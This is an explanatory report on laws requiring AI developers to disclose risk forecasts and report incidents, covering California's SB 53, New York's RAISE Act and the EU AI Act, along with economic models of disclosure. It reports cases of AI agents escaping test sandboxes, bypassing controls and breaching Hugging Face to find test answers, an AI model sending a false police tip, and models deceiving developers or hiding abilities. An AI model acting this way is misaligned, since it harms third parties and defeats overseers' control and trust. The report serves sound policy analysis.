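# Mandatory Disclosure of AI Risk Forecasts and Incident Warnings

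## What disclosure rules for AI risk require

A disclosure rule for AI risk legally requires someone to tell an authority, the public or a threatened party what they know about harm from an AI system. Most such rules apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Rules of this kind took effect in the European Union in August 2025 and in California in January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. These laws mainly require companies to describe how they manage risk and to report certain harms after they occur. Two further duties are disputed, one to reveal what a company expects its systems to become capable of and one to warn the people those systems may hurt. Some proposals would extend either duty to outsiders, such as testers and professional forecasters, who know something about a developer's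 systems.

### Why developers know more than anyone else

The case for such laws starts from an imbalance of information. A developer chooses a model's training data, is the first to see its scores on tests of hacking or biology, and keeps the logs of what it did. A government sees what the developer publishes or hands over, and a business customer sees how the model behaves inside one product. A bystander, such as a hospital whose network an AI agent attacks, sees nothing until the attack. (An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser or a command line.) In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) described an "inherent information deficit between industry and government". They contrasted AI with aviation, where regulators may inspect new aircraft technology, and with finance, where supervisors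 get privileged access to new products. Several of them worked at Google DeepMind, so some people within the industry share this concern.

Releasing a model narrows the gap less than one might expect. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) points out that training fixes a model's capabilities and every product built on the model inherits them, so no single application reveals them all.

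The gap between what a company knows and what outsiders know is widest for an unreleased model. No customer has used it and no independent researcher can test it, but the company may already be using it to write code or test other models. Such internal use can cause harm. Schwab and colleagues cite a July 2026 account by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. It describes nineteen events across ten evaluation runs in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. According to CNA, OpenAI said the same month that its agents had bypassed internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face.

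Developers do not detect every incident themselves, though. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. When many users are each harmed slightly, the harm may become apparent only when they complain. A rule that collects reports only from developers will miss some of this harm, which is a reason to let members of the public file reports too, as California does.

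### Forecasts, incident reports and warnings

A risk forecast gives an estimated date or probability for an AI system gaining a dangerous capability or causing harm. An incident report describes something that has already gone wrong, and is sent to an authority or published. An incident warning goes to people who may be harmed, so that they can protect themselves.

Suppose a developer called Larkfield is training a model it has not released. In March, its safety team tests the model on hacking exercises, then writes a memo estimating a 60% chance that by September the model will be able to break into an ordinary company network without human help. The memo is a forecast, since nothing has gone wrong yet and the team may be mistaken.

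In July an agent running on the model gets out of its test environment, enters the servers of a hospital billing firm, and copies patient records. Larkfield stops the run and sends a state agency an incident report, a letter stating the date, what the agent did, and that the model was in internal use. Larkfield also gives incident warnings by telephone to the billing firm and to two other companies whose servers the agent probed, telling them which passwords to replace and which network addresses to block. If a network filter had stopped the agent before it reached anyone's servers, the event would have been a near miss, meaning one that could have caused serious harm but did not.

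A company required to produce one of these need not produce the others. An agency that reads the report two weeks later can look for a pattern across companies, but the billing firm needed a warning in time to change its passwords that afternoon. The March memo might have helped both of them prepare, but a law that applies only after an incident would not require the company to disclose it. Such a law might not cover even the July theft, since it may define reportable incidents as those that cause death, injury or enormous losses.

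### The choices that every rule makes

Any disclosure rule has to settle who must disclose what, when, to whom, and under what penalty. For incident reporting, Schwab and colleagues describe four elements (a body to report to, an event that triggers the duty, a deadline, and a consequence for failing to report) and argue that the duty cannot be enforced if any of them is missing. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) is a working example of these choices in law.

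SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so a company cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. If the company and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has additional obligations.

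What a company must disclose depends on its size. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents and publish a short report with each new model, covering basics such as its intended uses. Large developers must also publish a framework that explains how they identify and manage catastrophic risk. With each release, they must include summaries of their risk assessments and the results. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

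Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. This is the part of SB 53 that covers unreleased models and comes closest to requiring a forecast, though the statute requires neither a date nor a probability. The summaries are due every three months by default, but a developer may set another "reasonable schedule" by writing to the state. Public reports on a model are due by the day of its release, and incident reports are due within days of discovery.

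SB 53 requires developers to publish their frameworks and model reports on their own websites. They send incident reports and internal-use summaries in confidence to the Office of Emergency Services, California's disaster agency, and these documents are exempt from the state's public-records law. From 2027 the Office will publish a yearly digest of incidents with the names removed. SB 53 does not require developers to warn the people at risk directly. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, which then decides whether to warn the public. Developers that break these duties are subject to a civil fine.

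Kolt and colleagues proposed that the type of information should determine who receives it. Details of current and planned training runs would go only to government. Risk assessments, incidents, near misses and evidence of dangerous capabilities would also go to other developers and independent experts. They concede that the categories are hard to separate, because a new technique for making a model behave safely also reveals how the company builds its models, which it may want to keep from rivals.

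The choice of audience for disclosures affects the rest of the design. A company writing for the public will leave out anything a rival or attacker could use. Confidential reports to an agency can include more detail, but everyone else then has to trust the agency to understand the reports and act on them.

### Commercial restriction and secrecy for safety

The main alternative to a legal duty is commercial restriction, which means limiting access to risk information for business reasons, through secrecy, contract, price or membership. Larkfield could keep the March memo secret so that competitors do not learn how far its model has come. It could also sell the findings to banks and insurers as a paid briefing, or share them with a cloud provider under a confidentiality agreement. Some of these arrangements get the information to people who can use it, but the billing firm would receive it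 only if it were a customer or partner.

Companies also withhold information for safety, which differs from withholding it for business reasons even when the same document is involved. An information hazard is a risk created by spreading true information. For example, a precise account of how Larkfield's agent escaped might help someone else repeat the escape. That is a good reason to keep the method out of a press release, but a much weaker reason to keep it from a government agency with secure systems, and no reason to keep the billing firm from learning that its passwords have been compromised. Business reasons cover anything a competitor would value, whether or not it is dangerous. One rough test is whether the company would still refuse to give the information to a recipient who could keep it secure and had no commercial use for it.

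SB 53 lets a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as the underlying concern permits, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Readers can therefore often learn the developer's reason for a redaction, but they cannot tell whether the redaction is justified.

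Some arrangements are harder to classify. Kolt and colleagues proposed that only developers who contribute safety information should receive it from others. The purpose is to stop companies from using others' information without sharing their own, which is not a commercial motive in the ordinary sense. But a small software firm that did not take part would learn as little from such an exchange as from a paid one.

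### The laws as of December 2026

California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026). New York's governor signed the final version of the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act stays close to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the required frameworks and model reports as identical, and Sidhu and colleagues note that New York adopted California's definition of a critical safety incident. The statement of purpose in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also follows California's almost word for word. A large developer active in both states will therefore have to report much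 the same information to a California agency that handles disasters and a New York agency that supervises banks and insurers.

The EU's duty to report serious incidents is in Article 55 of the AI Act. It applies to any company whose general-purpose model poses what the Act calls "systemic risk". Under Article 113, the Act's duties on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. The 2025 Code of Practice explains how to meet them.

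| Rule | Companies covered | Date of effect | Receiving body |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | 1 January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of models above 10^26 operations that are developed, deployed or operating in New York; $500 million revenue line for large developers | 1 January 2027 | New office within the Department of Financial Services |
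| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | 2 August 2025 | European AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice | Providers that have signed it | 2025, voluntary | European AI Office |

The New York thresholds come from IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* (computing power) and the National Law Review (revenue). Illinois also has a frontier AI law, SB 315. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, says California's law inspired the Illinois and New York frameworks, among others.

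Europe's computing threshold is a tenth of the American one, so the AI Act covers models that SB 53 does not. The Code contains the most detailed instructions, but as Schwab and colleagues stress, it binds only the companies that chose to sign. The thresholds may also change, because from January 2027 California's Department of Technology must review each year whether the state's definitions still identify the companies at the frontier.

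### The federal position in the United States

At the federal level, when CNA surveyed the law on 16 September 2026, no single statute was aimed at frontier developers, and no broad rule required them to disclose dangerous model behavior that had not yet caused concrete harm. A bill before Congress would have required them to report conduct such as attempts to evade human oversight. On 10 November, Ziosi and her co-authors still described a federal government that "grapples with similar questions".

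Older laws partly cover AI risk disclosure. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. All 50 states require notice to people whose personal data leaks in certain kinds of breach, and the Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misrepresents the safety of its products. In the Larkfield example, the stolen patient records would probably require a breach notice. Neither the March memo nor a near miss in July would trigger any of these laws, because neither involves leaked data, a loss to investors or an injured consumer.

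Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least as strict as the state's, and a developer may then comply by meeting the federal standard instead.

### How rare such duties are elsewhere

Schwab and colleagues searched the law and official guidance of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya. As of 30 July 2026, their database holds 105 records on serious incident reporting, of which 27 are operative provisions and 78 are confirmed absences, meaning that the researchers completed a defined search and found no duty. Counted by jurisdiction rather than by record, ten of the twenty have no reporting duty of their own, although two of them, France and Germany, are bound by the EU's.

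The figure of 27 overstates how much reporting the law requires, because it includes provisions that only recommend reporting. Nine of the 27 are addressed to the companies that provide the AI, and only three of those nine, all in EU law, are binding and in force. Korea is the only other jurisdiction in the sample that wrote binding duties for providers of general-purpose AI on its own initiative, but its AI statute created no channel for reporting incidents. Its one reporting provision is in voluntary guidelines for financial companies.

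The findings also depend on what the researchers counted. They looked for duties triggered by serious harm as the OECD defines it (for instance, death, serious injury, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure), so a rule that covered only near misses would not appear. They excluded defense and national security, as well as China and the United States, including California's law. The researchers acknowledge that the EU did well partly because their criteria were based in part on the EU's own Act.

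The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a second survey that used a different method, reached a similar result. It assessed 24 countries on public information up to 31 August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

The rules require even less sharing of forward-looking information. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions in the mapping have at least one provision on assessing systemic risk before it turns into harm, but fewer than a quarter of those provisions require anyone to share the result with a named authority, and 65% expressly do not. This may not matter much when a public body does the assessment, but a company can keep its assessment to itself.

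## When companies disclose risks without being forced to

A company may publish its risk assessment even when no law requires it to. Economists have argued since the early 1980s that customers will push it to do so, because they take a seller's silence as a sign of bad news. If this pressure worked on AI developers, a disclosure law would mostly require what they would do anyway. The argument is sound under its assumptions, but the AI market fits several of them badly. Later work also found that a disclosure law can backfire by giving companies a reason not to look for risks.

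### Why silence can count as bad news

Suppose five developers sell similar models to businesses. Each has tested its own model and knows its safety score, from 0 to 1. The scores are 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Buyers know this list but not which score belongs to which developer. They pay for the safety they expect, so a model known to score 0.7 sells for $700,000. If they don't know a model's score, they pay for the average of the scores it could have. Each developer must either publish its true score or say nothing.

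If all five developers stay silent, buyers pay $500,000 for each model. The two safest developers can get more by publishing, so they do. Buyers then know that any silent developer is one of the other three, so they offer less for its model.

| Scores of the silent developers | What buyers pay a silent developer | Who gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | $500,000 | 0.9 and 0.7 |
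| 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | $300,000 | 0.5 |
| 0.3, 0.1 | $200,000 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | $100,000 | nobody |

Every developer except the least safe one has a reason to publish its score, and the least safe one gains nothing by staying silent because buyers can work out its score anyway. Economists call this process unraveling.

The rounds only make the logic easier to follow. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) showed that buyers can reach the same conclusion in one step by considering the seller's motives, even when the seller is a monopolist. In its example, a closed box holds between 0 and 100 apples. A seller who says "at least six" must have exactly six, since with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. By the same logic, a seller who says nothing has an empty box.

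Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result with a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. The buyer assumes the worst about anything the salesman leaves out, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything that matters to the purchase.

Grossman concluded that there is no case for compelling disclosure by law where disclosure costs nothing. He also thought a broad law could make things worse, because sellers who feared being sued over an omission would publish so much material, much of it irrelevant, that buyers could no longer pick out the facts that separate a good product from a bad one. But he asked readers to treat the policy conclusion with "extreme caution", because the theorem fails when disclosure is costly.

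The size of that failure can be calculated with a rule from Smith's Stanford lecture notes, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*. A firm is on the borderline between disclosing and staying silent when its own value, minus the cost of disclosing, equals the average value of all the firms below it. If safety scores are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average below a borderline T is T/2, so T is twice the cost. If a score of 1 is worth $1 million and a developer must spend $100,000 to have its results verified and published, every developer with a score under 0.2 stays silent. Any help that publication gives to competitors also counts as a cost.

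Buyers must also be able to check what the seller tells them. Anyone can count apples after buying the box, and an outside laboratory can rerun a published test if the developer gives it access to the model. A risk forecast is much harder to check. If a developer puts the chance of a serious incident this year at 1% and nothing happens, that outcome was likely whether the true figure was 1% or 5%. Grossman's answer for qualities that nobody can verify was a warranty, in which the seller promises to pay if the product fails. Buyers will suspect a seller who offers less than full cover. He was somewhat surprised that sellers do not use warranties more often.

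Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time to take in only some of the salesman's data. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports as many of his most favorable results as the buyer can absorb and leaves out the rest. A sensible buyer assumes that the missing results are no better than the worst one reported, but still never sees them. A developer that ran forty safety tests and described only the ten most favorable would be doing the same thing.

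In a footnote, Grossman gave what may be the best argument for applying a disclosure law to AI. A buyer who cares about a few specific facts can ask for them, and can learn something from a refusal to answer. A legal duty to disclose looks more useful when the possible defects are so many or so vague that the buyer doesn't know what to ask. His example was a house, but AI models fit better, since even their developers keep finding behavior they did not expect. Before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, few customers would have thought to ask a developer whether its test agents had ever broken into another company.

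Developers' disclosures before the American laws took effect suggest that unraveling was incomplete at best. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry, including data acquisition, safety and security practices, testing before release, and effects after release. This finding counts against the prediction that all but the worst firms will disclose, although it does not show which of the prediction's assumptions failed.

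### When buyers cannot tell who has evidence

In the five-developer example, everyone knew that every developer had a score. Milgrom pointed out that his own model relied on a similar assumption. The buyer could verify both the salesman's data and the claim "I have reported everything I know." Milgrom suggested studying what happens without that assumption.

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information, such as an annual earnings forecast, that would move their company's share price but not change its future earnings. Smith explains that the resulting model, which Jung and Kwon developed further in 1988, rests on one change, which is that some managers have no information and cannot prove that they have none. When a manager discloses nothing, investors therefore cannot tell whether the manager has bad news or no news.

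The effect is large even in a simple case. Suppose a model's safety score is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, and half of all developers have tested their models. The other half know no more than buyers do. A tested developer with a borderline score, T, earns the same by publishing as by staying silent. Tested developers above T publish, and those below it stay silent.

The silent developers are then a mixture of two groups:

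- Untested developers make up 1/2 of the market, and their average safety is 1/2.
- Tested developers with scores below T make up T/2 of the market, and their average safety is also T/2.

Buyers pay a silent developer the average across the mixture. To find it, multiply each group's size by its average safety, add the results, and divide by the combined size:

(1/4 + T²/4) ÷ (1/2 + T/2) = (1 + T²) ÷ (2 + 2T)

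A developer exactly on the borderline gets T if it publishes and this average if it does not, and the two must be equal. This gives T² + 2T − 1 = 0, whose positive solution is √2 − 1, or about 0.41.

So 41% of the developers that hold evidence hide it. Their models have an average safety of about 0.21 but sell for $414,000, twice what an informed buyer would pay. Untested developers bear part of the cost, because their models are worth $500,000 on average but also sell for $414,000. Buyers pay less for these models because they suspect that any silent developer may be hiding evidence, and about 29% of silent developers are doing so.

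Unraveling stops here because the untested developers keep up the price that silent developers can get. With five tested developers, that price fell each time a better one published its results and left the silent group. Untested developers have nothing to publish, so they stay in that group, and their average quality keeps the price from falling as far.

Even a few developers without evidence make it possible for others to hide bad results, because outsiders can't tell the two groups apart. If p is the share of developers without evidence, the same calculation gives a borderline of √p ÷ (1 + √p), and tested developers who score below it stay silent. The borderline is about 0.24 when 90% of developers have tested their models and about 0.09 when 99% have.

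How well this describes AI depends on the kind of evidence. Nobody doubts that the largest developers have measured how well their models write code or break into computers. Smith makes a similar point about ordinary companies, whose managers often clearly have the information, so the cost of disclosing it better explains their silence. Dye's explanation fits less routine evidence, because an outsider can't know whether a developer has studied its model's tendency to hide its abilities during tests, or whether its safety team has written a forecast like the March memo at Larkfield, the invented developer whose agent later stole patient records. Larkfield could say nothing about the memo, and customers would have no particular reason to suspect it existed.

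A later paper by Dye, *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, suggests a possible remedy. He found that the borderline falls as investors become more likely to know whether a firm has received information. A law could therefore require developers to list the tests they have run and the assessments they have written, but not to publish the results. Customers would then notice if a listed result never appeared, and they could draw the same conclusion as the buyer of the apple box.

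### How a duty to disclose can discourage testing

The discussion so far has treated the number of developers with evidence as fixed, but developers choose whether to test. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) studies how a disclosure law changes that choice.

The example with the 0.41 borderline shows the problem most clearly. Suppose a test costs half of the developers $100,000 and costs the other half far more than it could ever earn them. Buyers care only about average safety and cannot see whether a developer has run a test. When disclosure is voluntary, a developer that does not test sells its model for $414,000. A developer that tests can publish a score above 0.414 and collect the difference, or stay silent about a lower score and still receive $414,000. The chance of a score above the borderline is 0.586, and the average gain in that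 case is half that, or 0.293. Multiplying the two gives about 0.17, so the test is worth about $170,000. This exceeds the $100,000 cost, so half of the developers run the test.

Now suppose the law requires developers to publish every result. Buyers no longer treat silence as a bad sign, because a silent developer that obeys the law has not tested, and its model sells for the overall average of $500,000. A developer that tests must sell at the price its score implies, which is also $500,000 on average. Testing doesn't raise the expected price, so no developer will pay $100,000 for it. Buyers therefore learn nothing about any model, whereas under the voluntary rule they learned the true safety of about 29% of models, all of them fairly safe. A law that made developers list their tests would also leave them with no reason to pay for testing, since buyers would treat silence about a listed test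 as a bad result.

Polinsky and Shavell prove that, in their own model, a test always has some value to a firm even under a duty to disclose. Firms in the model set a price, their sales depend on what customers know, and a firm that learns its product's risk can adjust to it. But the value is always higher without the duty because, as in the example, a firm that tests can hide a bad result, and a firm that does not test faces customers' suspicion.

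Whether the duty helps or harms society overall depends on the values and costs involved. Polinsky and Shavell measure welfare as the value consumers get from a product, minus the harm they suffer and the costs of production and testing. In one of their examples, 90% of consumers value a product at 5 and the other 10% value it at 7. The product will do harm of either 4 or 6. Half of the firms must spend 0.2 to find out which, and the other half must spend 1.

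If the lower harm has an 80% chance, the firms with cheap tests run them whether or not the law makes them disclose the results. The duty to disclose then only gives consumers more information, raising welfare from 0.70 to 0.79. If the lower harm has only a 25% chance, a test is worth 0.175 to a firm under the duty, which is less than the cheapest test costs, so no firm tests and welfare is 0.15. Without the duty, a test is worth 0.218, so the firms with cheap tests run them and welfare is 0.163. The better policy therefore changes with this one probability, and Polinsky and Shavell say they found no neat general rule for when each is better.

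These figures should not be applied directly to AI. Developers run many tests for commercial reasons. For example, they test how well a model finds flaws in software because they can sell that ability. A disclosure duty is unlikely to stop those tests. It is more likely to discourage research whose only use is to reveal a danger, such as a study of whether a model would resist being shut down.

Polinsky and Shavell's model also leaves out repairs. Firms choose how carefully to make the product before they learn how harmful it is, so a test never leads to a safer product. An AI developer that finds a problem can retrain the model, add safeguards or delay the release. Abandoning a test therefore does more harm than in the model, because a flaw that could have been fixed goes unnoticed. But developers also have less to fear from testing under a disclosure duty, since they can fix a flaw and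 publish the better result next to the bad one. They also have more reason to fix a flaw they cannot hide. It is not obvious whether the harm from abandoned tests outweighs these benefits.

### Joining the duty to disclose to a duty to test

The simplest reply is to require testing as well as disclosure. Polinsky and Shavell accept that if a government could perfectly control how much firms investigate their products, it should also make firms disclose what they find, because the disclosure duty could no longer reduce testing. But they doubt whether regulators know enough to write the testing rules. American law requires bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one, and mattress makers to test for fire resistance but not for poisonous smoke. A law requiring AI developers to test for hacking ability could leave similar gaps if it did not specify how long the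 agent may work or which tools it may use.

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), Arnold and Llerena (2026) consider a law under which only a risk assessment triggers the duty to report. They argue that such a law rewards a company for skipping the assessment or doing it less rigorously, unless the law also sets minimum requirements for the assessment.

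California's SB 53 is partly open to this objection, because a large developer that does less to assess the risks of internal use has less to summarize for the state. The developer must also publish a risk framework, which makes it harder to skip assessment entirely, but it writes the framework itself and can choose a method that requires little work.

Arnold and Llerena also suggest letting companies combine their reports and remove their names, so that nobody punishes a company for finding a problem. Disclosing a bad result discourages testing because it lowers the model's price. Anonymous reports, or confidential reports to an agency, would avoid this, so in the calculation above a test would keep its full value of $170,000 to the developer. The drawback is that customers learn no more than under a voluntary rule, so the benefit of reporting depends on what the agency does with the report.

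They also write that as long as reporting is mostly voluntary, companies that volunteer information will face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. This is hard to reconcile with the theory of unraveling, since buyers in Grossman's market penalize sellers who stay silent. If AI developers expect to be penalized for disclosing, the safest of them may not want to go first.

OpenAI publicly described the Hugging Face attack, though it arguably had no legal duty to do so. Hugging Face had disclosed the breach five days earlier and attributed it to an autonomous AI agent, so the episode provides little evidence of what a developer would do if the victim had noticed nothing.

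### Harm to people who are not customers

In all of these models, the person who buys the product is the person it may hurt, so a seller's price falls when buyers expect the product to be dangerous. That is roughly true of a car with bad brakes, although the car also endangers pedestrians. But most victims of the catastrophes that SB 53 is meant to prevent would never have bought anything from the developer. Arnold and Llerena describe Hugging Face as an "uninvolved third party".

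Suppose Larkfield and a rival sell equally useful models, and each model is expected to cause $20,000 of harm a year to the customer who uses it. Larkfield's model is also expected to cause $200,000 of harm a year to outsiders, while the rival's is expected to cause $50,000. If customers care only about their own losses, they will pay the same for both models, so the rival earns nothing by disclosing that its model is safer for outsiders. Since the rival does not disclose this, customers cannot infer from Larkfield's silence that its model is more harmful, and they would not pay less for it if they knew.

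Unraveling starts only if the safest firm discloses first, and here the safest firm has no reason to. This failure is more basic than the one Dye described, because it happens even if the evidence costs nothing to publish, anyone can check it, and everyone knows both companies have it.

In practice, customers care somewhat about harm to others. A bank that rents an agent may worry that people will blame or sue the bank if the agent attacks someone, and some buyers would avoid a dangerous product on principle. Investors may worry about lawsuits against the developer. These concerns make the price reflect some of the harm to outsiders, but probably not all of it, so market pressure will still understate the total.

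Counting harm to outsiders also changes the argument about testing. Polinsky and Shavell's model counts only harm to consumers, who benefit from voluntary disclosure because firms test more and publish more good results, which lets them buy safe products with confidence. An outsider such as a hospital billing firm gains little from learning that someone else's model is safe. It needs to know which models are dangerous, and developers withhold those results when disclosure is voluntary. But outsiders also lose if a duty to disclose leads a developer to stop looking for dangers. Both points favor requiring tests as well as disclosure.

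Legal liability could also give firms some reason to disclose risks. Polinsky and Shavell find that if a firm must pay for all the harm its product does to customers, however careful it was, it makes no difference whether disclosure is voluntary or mandatory, because customers know they will be compensated. If the firm pays only when it was careless, it takes enough care to avoid paying, and the earlier results apply again. They add that where customers can take precautions, a firm that always pays has a reason to reveal even bad news, since precautions reduce the harm it must pay for.

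The same reasoning applies to outsiders. If Larkfield had to pay for every stolen patient record, it would want the billing firm to change its passwords quickly. This incentive depends on whether the victim can trace the attack to Larkfield and whether Larkfield can afford to pay, which is doubtful for harm on the scale that SB 53 describes. If the victim couldn't trace the attack without Larkfield's help, Larkfield might prefer to say nothing, because its warning would tell the billing firm whom to sue.

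## Which incidents must be reported, and how soon

Developers must report only incidents that meet a legal definition, and most of the definitions in force in 2026 require that serious harm has already happened. California officials concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the July attack on Hugging Face, and several proposals to make more kinds of incidents reportable followed.

### California's four categories

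The definition of a critical safety incident in SB 53, which Sidhu and colleagues quote in full, covers four kinds of event:

- **Tampering or theft.** Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury as a result. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model.)
- **Catastrophe.** A catastrophic risk, as the statute defines it, comes about and causes harm.
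- **Loss of control.** The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception.** A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside an evaluation designed to bring out such behavior, and only if it shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

Arnold and Llerena point out that Illinois uses the same definition as California and New York. An earlier version of New York's act tied incidents to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or to $1 billion in damage.

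Every category except deception requires harm to have already occurred. If a spy copied the weights of Larkfield's model and nobody was hurt, Larkfield would not have to report the theft, even though the thief could use the model for years. The theft of patient records by Larkfield's agent would not count as a loss of control, because it injured nobody, and the damage would fall far short of the $1 billion in the definition of catastrophic risk. An analysis by the California Assembly's privacy committee lists further limits on that definition, including that a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage.

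Under the statute, as reproduced by the legal research service Counsel Stack, developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. But the 24-hour duty applies only to events that already meet the definition of a critical safety incident, which requires that someone has been harmed or that the model has deceived its developer. If Larkfield caught an agent preparing to shut down a hospital's ventilators, and the agent had neither hurt anyone nor deceived Larkfield, the law would not require Larkfield to call the police.

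The report need only give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a brief description in plain language, and whether the event involved internal use of the model. The last item shows that SB 53 covers models a company has not released. The main obstacle to reporting incidents involving these models is the level of harm the definition requires.

### Serious incidents in the EU

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these results:

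- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The EU definition is much broader than California's list. A single death qualifies, whatever part the model played in it, and there is no fixed minimum for property damage. The theft of patient records might also qualify, because EU law treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right. But Sidhu and colleagues note that the EU definition, too, mainly covers harm that has already happened and leaves out near misses.

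Article 55 requires developers to report these incidents "without undue delay" but does not set a number of days. The Code of Practice sets specific deadlines for companies that have signed it. According to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm act legal, the Code also sets a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the copying of model weights. The Act's definition does not mention such breaches. A developer that has signed the Code therefore has five days to report a stolen model, even if nobody has been hurt.

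The Code's deadlines for deaths and for damage to infrastructure also apply when the company only reasonably suspects that its model was the cause. The first report must cover the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the available evidence, the company's response, and any action it recommends to the authorities. The company notes in the report anything it does not yet know. The final report adds an analysis of the root cause and any related patterns, which may include data on near misses. The European AI Office therefore receives information about near misses mainly as background to a serious incident.

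### The deadlines compared

New York has the shortest deadline that applies to every critical safety incident. It will give developers 72 hours to report one, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), which quotes the statute. Article 73 of the EU Act sets separate deadlines for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring or medicine.

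| Rule | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident with imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours from discovery |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended (from 1 January 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Without undue delay |
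| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk AI system | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days otherwise |
| EU Code of Practice | Disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Death | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

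Under the Code, companies must also send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

A deadline that runs from discovery does little to speed up reporting when the developer is slow to notice an incident. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case in which one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police during testing. The model sent it in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police learned of it in early October. The police complained about a delay of roughly two months, but nearly all of that time passed before Anthropic knew, so even a 24-hour deadline would have saved them only days. To shorten such a delay, a law would have to require developers to monitor their agents more closely.

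### The Hugging Face breach under California's test

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that the attackers were its own agents, running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had been testing how well they could hack, in a closed environment and without the filters that normally block such activity. The agents escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test.

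The attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face detected and stopped it before OpenAI had connected it to the test. As far as anyone has reported, the attack caused no physical injury and only limited financial loss, which rules out every category in SB 53 except deception. In July, Arnold and Llerena examined the conditions of that category and found each one uncertain.

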